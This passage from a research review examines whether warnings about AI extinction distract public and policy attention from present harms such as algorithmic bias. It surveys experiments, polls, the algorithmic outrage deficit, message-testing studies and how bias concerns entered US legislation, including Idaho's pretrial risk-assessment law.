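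Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them worked at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they weren't neutral observers. Their strongest points are about missing evidence, which doesn't prove the argument wrong. They also accept that there are some real trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

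Critics still question companies' motives for warning about AI. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that these warnings were part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### Limited worry and limited attention

Psychologists had already studied the first premise with other dangers. The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Researchers were able to test this during the Covid pandemic, which suddenly gave everyone a new worry.

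Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it less. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, describes the findings as mixed, citing some evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

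Sisco and colleagues' result suggests that attention may be limited even if worry isn't. Someone could spend an evening reading about extinction without thinking about biased software, and still tell a pollster the next day that bias is a serious problem. A survey of worry would not detect that kind of distraction.

Internet searches give a rough measure of attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches that found more interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" after talk of extinction became prominent in spring 2023 than in the months before. It also estimated how interest in extinction affected searches for 14 other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. More interest in extinction was associated with fewer searches for copyright, slightly fewer for AI ethics, and more for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The other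 ten topics showed no clear effect.

These estimates assume, probably wrongly, that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search. Still, they don't seem to show a general loss of attention to present harms. Reporters who covered the warnings often wanted a critic's response, which may have helped some critics become better known.

### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi tested distraction most directly, in three experiments. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read none. All three experiments ran in 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part more than once.

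In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They realised that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in Study 3.

The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines, with P values adjusted for the number of tests.

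| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
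| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, most of the lower seven effects should be negative. Six are positive, although only one of those is clearly different from zero after adjustment.

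The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. This is the best evidence for distraction in the three studies. The drop could be a contrast effect, in which losing a job to a machine seems less serious to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. In the larger Study 3, the rating rose slightly.

In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because a threat to humanity's survival should score much higher. Perhaps some people gave low impact ratings to events they didn't expect to happen, even though they were told to assume the events had happened. If so, the question measures impact poorly, and both the fall in Study 2 and the lack of one in Study 3 are weaker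 evidence.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. The study's three main questions weren't about worry, though. YouGov did ask about worry in its 2026 survey, which better supports Gilardi's conclusion.

### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

A high P value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. The confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

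For the impact rating in Study 3, the published effect and unadjusted P value (0.45) imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so the extinction headlines might have either lowered or raised the perceived impact of immediate harms. A 0.18-point fall would be more than half as large as the 0.31-point rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, which is on a scale of the same length. Study 3 is good evidence against a fall as large as Study 2's 0.42 points, but not against a small one.

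The interval for Study 2 runs from −0.71 to −0.13 at its widest. The two intervals barely overlap, but both include a fall of about 0.15 points. A fall of that size would not be zero, but it would be less than 2 percent of the scale's range, which is hardly the disaster the critics described.

The Study 2 result had a P value below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after it. The adjusted value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a difference of 0.001 is unimportant. Adjustment also makes a real effect easier to miss, which is a drawback when the main conclusion is that there is no effect.

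Repeating the study is a better check, and Hoes and Gilardi did so, though not exactly. Study 3 had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one for each kind of outcome. An effect limited to Britons, or to people who see a single statement, could therefore have been absent from Study 3.

To show that distraction is negligible, researchers would need an *equivalence test*. They would choose the smallest fall that would matter, say a tenth of a point, and check whether the confidence interval excludes a fall that large. Study 3's interval for impact would fail that test, though it would pass one with a limit of a quarter of a point.

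### What five headlines can't test

The participants read the headlines once and answered immediately. Years of coverage could have a larger effect than five headlines, or people could forget each story before the next one appears. Rewriting the headlines with ChatGPT made the groups easier to compare but removed the differences in style that make some stories more gripping than others. People who do paid surveys may also have read more about AI than most. And the experiments predate the hacking and the insiders' warnings of 2026, so readers today might respond more strongly to the same headlines.

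A more serious limitation is that the questions themselves reminded people of immediate harms. Someone who has just read about extinction may not think about biased software until a researcher asks how likely it is. Distraction in everyday life depends on what comes to mind without such a reminder. A better test would be to ask people an open question, such as what worries them most about AI, some days after they see the headlines.

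*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar open question, though without an experiment. The survey, conducted in June and July 2024, asked AI researchers around the world what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 answers coded, 10.6 percent named malicious use, the most common worry, while 4.5 percent named bias and only 3 percent named existential risk. After a year of extinction warnings, extinction was evidently not most researchers' main worry.

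The 3 percent figure slightly understates concern about powerful AI, because answers about alignment and control made up a separate 4 percent. It also covers only people's greatest worry, so it can't show how many considered extinction a serious risk. Without an earlier survey, nobody can tell whether bias would have scored higher in 2022. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless continue the argument of 2023 in more measured language, recommending that policymakers concentrate on present risks instead of speculating about future ones.

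The experiments also can't show what happens when one story replaces another, because the control group read nothing. A newspaper that publishes an article about extinction might otherwise have used the space for one about a wrongful arrest. Its readers would then learn less about wrongful arrests, even if the extinction article didn't change their other opinions. Bias usually appeared more often than extinction in the newspaper counts up to 2024, which suggests that such replacement wasn't common enough to put extinction ahead.

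Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how journalists, foundations or legislators spend their time. A survey participant can give two dangers a high rating, but a foundation with a fixed budget has less to spend on one if it spends more on the other. Even so, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, when extinction was prominent in the news, compared with $570,000 in 2021.

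Nobody appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with the same design since they were published in April 2025. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, still describes the question as contested. It contrasts their results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since only the argument about governance agendas concerns institutions. Narayanan has said publicly that he was wrong about distraction. He says he changed his mind well before Hoes and Gilardi published their results.

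### Do worries about AI rise together?

Some people who reject the distraction hypothesis also argue that worry about one danger of AI increases worry about others. An October 2025 survey of 403 Americans seems to support them. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that respondents rated their concern about 16 possible problems, including discrimination, job losses and superintelligence. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

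Correlations like these are weaker evidence against distraction than they appear. Suppose Ann has ten units of worry and gives six to bias and four to extinction, while Bob has four units and gives two to each. Ann worries more than Bob about both dangers, so the two worries are correlated across people. But if Ann's total is fixed, she can't worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. To test for this trade-off, researchers have to change one worry and measure the other. The correlations could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

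The survey also included a small experiment. About half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Extra detail about AI's dangers therefore had little effect on concern, perhaps because people had already made up their minds.

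Worry about extinction and worry about present harms might reinforce each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics can make other threats to humanity worse. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction. Anyone persuaded by either argument has a reason to care more about present harms after hearing an extinction warning. Most newspaper readers have probably never come across these arguments, but a warning could also make them worry more about present harms simply by lowering their trust in AI and its makers.

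The best evidence that talk of extinction reinforces concern about present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi's first study, in which extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. That result survived adjustment. In Study 3 the rise was 0.12 points and did not survive it. A small reinforcing effect is therefore more plausible than a large distracting one, but, like the evidence for distraction in Study 2, the evidence for it was clearest the first time and much less clear when the researchers tested it again.

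## Which messages produce outrage, changed beliefs or action

A message about AI can change what people believe, make them morally angry, or get them to act, and it can do any one of these without the others. Someone could read that a hospital's software underestimates how sick Black patients are and believe it, but feel no anger because nobody at the hospital meant any harm, and do nothing about it. Someone else might sign a petition against superintelligence because a friend asked, without any view on whether it will ever exist.

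Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines slightly changed a belief. Experiments on anger and willingness to act suggest the two stories have different weak points. People readily agree that a biased program is unfair, but it makes them less angry than a biased person would. Many people call extinction a serious danger when a pollster brings it up, but say other AI dangers would give them more reason to contact a politician.

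### The algorithmic outrage deficit

People are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, a finding called the *algorithmic outrage deficit*. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, which reports eight studies, seven of them preregistered, with nearly 4,000 participants. Most participants read about an invented company, AeonTech, that hired almost no women as software engineers. Women's applications had been given fewer stars than men's, either by a human-resources specialist or by a self-learning algorithm much like Amazon's abandoned hiring tool.

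The table shows the main comparisons. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Study | People analysed | Rating | Algorithm | Person | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 Americans | Prejudice behind the decisions, 0–100 | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
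| 2 | 770 Americans | Outrage, 0–100 | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage, 1–7 | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 783 Americans and Canadians, in four groups | Outrage, 1–7 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 225 American and Canadian men | Company's legal liability, 0–100 | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

The algorithm still made people angry, with a score of 61 out of 100. Levels of anger in the two groups in Study 2 also overlapped a great deal. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would be angrier roughly 38 percent of the time.

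In Studies 2 and 6, the difference in outrage wasn't statistically significant in the initial samples, and the researchers then recruited more people. Adding participants after seeing a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely. But the researchers preregistered the additions, and the deficit also appeared in five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination. The effect ranged from 0.26 in a broadly representative British sample of 1,503 people to 0.80 in a sample of only 122. In the British sample, the deficit was clear among men but not statistically significant among women.

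Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does because they see less prejudice in a machine. In Study 2, the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much prejudice each participant saw. This is only a correlation, so in Study 6 they tried to change the perceived prejudice. Some participants read that the algorithm came from a company known for being hostile to women, where 95 percent of the programmers were men and men earned more. Their outrage averaged 5.83, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human discriminator. When the company was instead described as run by women and paying both sexes equally, outrage averaged 4.96.

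A sexist programmer therefore removed the deficit. But the participants may just have been angry at a sexist company, whatever they thought of its algorithm. The researchers tried to rule this out in Study 7 by leaving out the programmers and describing the algorithm either as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions, or as a calculating tool. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice by 13 points out of 100, but outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which cancelled out the extra anger. That is possible, but the explanation for the deficit is still less well supported than the deficit itself.

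Among the Norwegian workers, the deficit was larger in those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. The deficit is a problem for anyone telling the bias story accurately, because "the program learned from skewed records" is often the correct explanation but sounds innocent. A journalist who names an executive who ignored a warning will probably make readers angrier than one who explains training data.

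### Anger at the program and blame for the company

Anger at a discriminatory act is different from anger at the company behind it. In Study 3, participants rated their outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices before and after learning about the discrimination. Outrage started at 24 points when the company screened applications with an algorithm and 11 when it used a person. Learning about the discrimination added 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the person. The smaller increase for the algorithm is the outrage deficit again, but using software didn't protect the company from anger. Outrage ended up at 65 with the algorithm and 60 with the person, a difference small enough to be chance.

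Study 8 measured liability only for intentional discrimination, which limits what its result implies for victims. Participants read that rejected women were suing on that ground, and the men who had read about an algorithm were less willing to hold the company liable. If they saw no intent in a piece of software, they may just have been applying the legal test. American law also allows some discrimination claims that don't require intent, which the study didn't cover.

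Less anger did not clearly lead to weaker demands. The Norwegian participants were about equally likely to want an apology, an internal audit and more effort to hire women, whether a person or a program had discriminated. But the study had only 155 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Later research supports the finding about anger more clearly than the finding about blame. In a study in China, *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that people reacted less strongly to discrimination by an AI system than by a person, whether it was based on education, age or sex. The differences in moral emotion were about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, larger than in most of the American studies, and the differences on the study's scale of moral behaviour were similar. A 2025 preprint of the study, *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial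 Intelligence Decision-Making*, also cites earlier experiments that measured something closer to action than ratings of outrage: people were less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory system if it was an AI.

A Dutch experiment with 2,483 people found no such leniency towards public bodies. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found that participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. Participants assigned less responsibility when an outside developer had built the algorithm, so an agency might escape some blame by buying its software. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) similarly found that unfairness increased the blame people put on an AI system's developer and user, but not on the system itself.

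In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023), participants judged identical predictions about who would repay a loan. They thought the predictions less fair when they came from a statistical model than when they came from a human analyst, and bias against women widened the gap. This finding is compatible with the outrage deficit if people distrust algorithms more but take their faults less personally. Bigman and colleagues' participants were less angry when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but they also thought it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen applications.

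Outrage is therefore a poor measure of whether the public will tolerate biased software, because people can want an algorithm removed without hating it.

### Does explaining the bias help?

Popular accounts of algorithmic bias usually explain that algorithms inherit human prejudice. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 716 people who read about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Telling them that algorithms learn from past human decisions had little or no effect on their opinions. Most already thought the algorithm was unfair and wouldn't have trusted it, so there may have been little room for further change.

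Information about historical injustice in hiring did change attitudes, making white participants more negative about the algorithm and participants from racial minorities more positive. The researchers suggest that a reminder of people's unfair hiring in the past can make an algorithm look like the better option. If they are right, a standard part of the bias story could reassure some of the people it is about.

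Research on people who are themselves at risk of discrimination is similarly mixed. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision, which might or might not have involved discrimination, reacted less negatively if it came from an AI, because they assumed the AI was fairer. Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of legally protected groups reacted more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. This resembles the result with the sexist programmers, where people also objected more when the discrimination looked human.

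A message can also fail because people don't notice the bias. In an experiment reported in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024), some participants saw that a bank's algorithm had mistakenly granted loans to 10.8 percent of men and 6.2 percent of women. Only 47 percent of them recognised that it favoured men, and 29 percent thought it favoured women. Among people who saw an algorithm with nearly equal error rates, just 30 percent realised that it treated the groups equally. Error rates are also the main evidence in *Machine Bias*, which may be why its effect on readers depended so much on its two mugshots and life stories.

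### Which messages people say they would act on

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to compare reasons for acting on AI risk, and published the results that November. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. For each question, they chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

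Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least motivating. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well, but it can't show how many people each would motivate. Even the lowest-ranked theme could motivate thousands, or the top one hardly anyone. The researchers also measured what people said would make them act, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything or contacted anyone. The difference between what people say and what they do may matter for messages about jobs. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about employment but rarely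 connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Each theme had three messages, so one badly written message can greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health did poorly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its messages as most and least motivating about equally often. Extinction messages might also have done better with a different speaker or a more concrete story.

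The paper combines research with advice for campaigners. Its authors want public pressure for AI regulation, and they recommend starting with everyday harms and using the resulting laws to guard against catastrophe. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last in the survey. But they had already argued from psychology that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that could happen to them, and they present the survey as confirmation. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for messages about AI.

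The survey's six themes did not include algorithmic bias. The closest was inequality, which also did poorly, though people aged 25 to 34 were more receptive to it. The results suggest that both dominant stories may motivate people less than worries about work and children do. They are not evidence that campaigners should replace warnings about extinction with stories about discrimination.

The researchers also compared Google searches before and after major news about AI. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when AI scientists and company heads published their statement, but remained rare. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside searches about AI and suicide. The news that month included the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide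 led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. This pattern supports the emphasis on children, but other events could have contributed, and people who look up regulation aren't necessarily demanding it.

### The Harvard book talk

Another study examined the effects of hearing the extinction argument at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that training on human writing makes AI systems easier to align. The audience asked questions at the end.

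*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey results from an event that about 180 people attended. The 89 people whose surveys from before and after the event could be matched estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from broad ranges, and the median moved up only one range, from 50 to 70 percent. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

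| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The less people knew about the subject, the more their views tended to change. The obvious explanation is that the arguments were new to them, while people who knew the subject had already made up their minds. Newcomers might also have been easier for any confident speaker to sway. The fall among experts is based on only two people, so it is very weak evidence.

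The share of people who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. Average confidence in the risk estimates rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, they were already far more concerned than American voters, 70 percent of whom agreed with the same priority statement in 2023, or Harvard undergraduates, roughly 40 percent of whom agreed in 2024. Because the audience was so self-selected, the results can't be used to predict how the general public would respond, and a hostile audience might have moved the other way or walked out.

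The study also had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the arguments. People might have raised their estimates because they were sitting among worried strangers, guessed what the organisers hoped to see, or had spent an hour thinking about the question. Randomly assigning some of them to a talk on another subject would have helped. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left because they were unimpressed, the answers from people who completed both surveys exaggerate the change.

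Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems in print. The survey is reasonable evidence that a long, sympathetic hearing can make interested people somewhat more worried by the end of the night. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people planned to act, or check how they felt a month later. Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they exposed people to much less of the argument.

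### Does September 2026 contradict the message test?

Eleven months after the message test, insiders' warnings about extinction were in the news around the world, and YouGov found liberals much more concerned about extinction than in 2023. This does not necessarily mean that Trippenbach and colleagues were wrong about extinction messages.

But YouGov measured concern, while the message test ranked reasons to act. Answering a poll takes little effort. To show that the warnings had mobilised people, researchers would need counts of petition signatures, letters to representatives, donations or votes, preferably with a record of whether the people who acted had seen the warnings. A rise in concern is also consistent with the ranking, because extinction could have become a much stronger reason to act than it was in 2025 and still rank below jobs and children.

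The September warnings were also quite unlike the survey's messages, since they came from insiders and followed the AI agents' hacking. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction fails to motivate people partly because nothing in their experience resembles it. By that reasoning, the hacking should have made extinction messages more effective, and the October 2025 ranking may already be out of date. Repeating the survey with the same 18 messages would be a cheap way to find out, and adding a real petition at the end would show whether anyone who picked a message was prepared to act on it.

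## Policy attention, and how bias claims reached legislation

Surveys and experiments on the public can't settle how far the bias story influenced policy, because governments can act on a story that most voters have never heard. What officials wrote, debated and passed is more direct evidence.

Researchers measure policy attention much as they measure news coverage, by coding hearings, bills and official documents. They can count how many documents mention bias at all, or calculate what share of the problems in those documents concern bias. Bias usually appears much less prominent by the second measure.

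Political attention to AI does not always lead to law. American state legislators introduced 191 bills about AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law that year, according to Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Laws also do little until someone enforces them. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, mainly to address algorithmic discrimination, but repealed it two years later, before it had applied to any decision.

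### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how an issue gets onto a government's agenda. He described three partly independent streams of activity. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a shocking event or a striking statistic. In the second, specialists work on proposals and drop those that are unworkable, too expensive or at odds with what policymakers value. The third is politics, which covers the public mood, interest groups and who holds office. An issue advances when somebody joins a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment before the opportunity passes.

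A story such as ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the program that scored defendants, belongs mainly to the first stream. It can turn "courts use software" into "courts use software that wrongs Black defendants", and it may also affect politics by changing the public mood. It contributes much less to the second stream, because a reader of *Machine Bias* learns that risk scores go wrong but not what a legislature should require of them. If Kingdon is right, a story about bias could attract a lot of attention and still lead to a law about something else.

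### Bias without the scandals

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff used Kingdon's account to study 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had listed as its key texts on AI. He read about 2,300 pages and coded the problems, solutions and events in each paragraph.

Fairness and bias came up in 41 of the 63 documents, so the subject had reached federal agencies. But only 10 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 mentioned a more conventional event, such as a technical advance or a move by a rival country. Schiff was somewhat surprised to find so little about biased facial recognition and sexist hiring software, which were already famous by then. The documents hardly mentioned warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk either.

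Bias also got less space than the count of 41 suggests. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up about 16 percent of the problems discussed. Economic innovation was the dominant frame in 40 documents and ethics in 12. Agencies often presented ethics as a means to innovation. The Department of Commerce, for instance, noted that suspicions of bias might slow the public's acceptance of AI.

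This is weak evidence against the influence of the famous cases. An official could have read *Machine Bias*, become worried and then written about fairness without mentioning it, since agency reports don't usually include personal stories. Schiff was also the only coder, and he left out legislative hearings, where a victim's story is more likely to come up. His results do show that these documents contain few citations linking federal policy's concern about bias to a particular story.

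### Whether Congress followed the public

If stories affect policy through public opinion, Congress should talk more about AI after the public does. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested this using 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Software searched these texts for words associated with three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries.

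The ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half of all tweets on AI by members of Congress, overtaking the innovation frame. Its share of the public's tweets on AI rose only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. The table shows how much more members of Congress tweeted in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

| Subject | Average tweets by Congress per week | Increase | P value |
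|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation, but had no special influence on its attention to ethics. The first conclusion is reasonable, though the public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same news. The second is less certain, because the P value for ethics implies a 95 percent interval from roughly −5 to +31 percent, which easily includes an effect as large as the one for innovation. The whole of Congress posted about two tweets a week on ethics, so the study could hardly have estimated the effect precisely.

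People who tweet with the hashtag "#AI" are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and they probably include many people selling something. The steep rise in attention to ethics in Congress is the more reliable result. Since the public's tweets barely changed, members of Congress probably picked up the subject elsewhere, perhaps from academics, campaign groups or the press.

### Stories sent to legislators

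A field experiment offers better evidence that a story can get a policymaker's attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some told a story, some offered expert information, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and another about ethics.

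One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link, or signed up for or attended a webinar about AI.

Stories raised legislators' engagement by 34 percent over the control messages, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. This contradicts the common assumption that politicians want facts and experts on technical subjects. The ethical version did as well as the economic one, whatever the legislator's party, which suggests that bias wasn't at a disadvantage against the race with China, at least in an email.

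A click takes very little attention, though, and an assistant may have made it. The control messages linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the increase could come from offering something about AI to open. Nobody in the experiment had to support a bill, let alone one an industry opposed.

Legislators' answers to a follow-up survey suggest that the parties share a general concern about AI but disagree about regulation and police use. The survey reached 129 legislative offices in 44 states, about 2 percent of those invited. According to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans wanted formal government regulation. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the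 risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

Hatz and colleagues got similar results when they surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 percent in the first survey to 74 percent in the second, which followed the release of ChatGPT. Fifty-two percent favoured auditing hiring software for bias, compared with 80 percent who wanted stricter data privacy rules.

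### Two hundred sets of principles

Before most legislatures had voted on AI laws, companies, governments and campaign groups published ethical guidelines for AI. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues collected 200 of these guidelines from 37 countries and coded each by the dangers that motivated it. "Short-term" documents dealt with problems of current technology, such as algorithmic discrimination and loss of privacy. "Long-term" ones dealt with concerns about possible future systems, including superintelligence and threats to human existence.

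Of the 200 documents, 47 percent were classed as short-term only, 52 percent as both short-term and long-term, and about 2 percent as long-term only. The review also gives this last figure as 1.5 percent, which would be three documents. The combined category included documents about lost jobs, autonomous weapons and environmental damage, which could qualify without mentioning superintelligence. The counts are good evidence that hardly anyone wrote guidelines about distant dangers alone, but they don't show how many documents mentioned extinction.

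Nearly two thirds of the guidelines appeared between 2017 and 2019. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the COMPAS investigation and Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, both from 2016, may have contributed to this increase, along with the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and a death caused by a self-driving Uber car in 2018. The dates fit, but investment in AI was growing at the same time, and the review's data complicate this explanation. Fairness was already among the most cited principles in 2014, two years before *Machine Bias*, although there were few guidelines then. By 2018 the most cited principle was transparency.

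Governments, too, called for transparency more than anything else, in 89.5 percent of their documents, whereas campaign groups most often called for fairness. It is much easier to require that people be told how a system works than to require that the system be fair. However, 98 percent of the guidelines proposed only non-binding measures.

### How Idaho's bias bill became a transparency law

In 2019 Idaho became the first American state to pass a law on using algorithms to assess defendants before trial, the use that had made COMPAS notorious. The law's passage, which Jacobson and colleagues reconstructed from hearings, amendments and votes, is an unusually clear example of how a legislature can change a claim about bias.

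The bill's original version would have required proof that a risk assessment tool was "free of bias". In the House committee, supporters argued that these tools let racial bias into the courts. A Republican opponent, Representative Hartgen, denied that there was any such bias. The defence lawyers' association, which might have been expected to support the bill, also objected. Its representative, Mark Manweiler, said that the existing bail system was already unfair to poor people and that risk assessments could help replace it. In his view, the bill would block that remedy because of a theoretical bias.

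The proposal also had a practical problem, since nobody could explain how the state would validate a tool as free of bias. The dispute over COMPAS had shown that standards of fairness can conflict, so Idaho would first have had to choose one.

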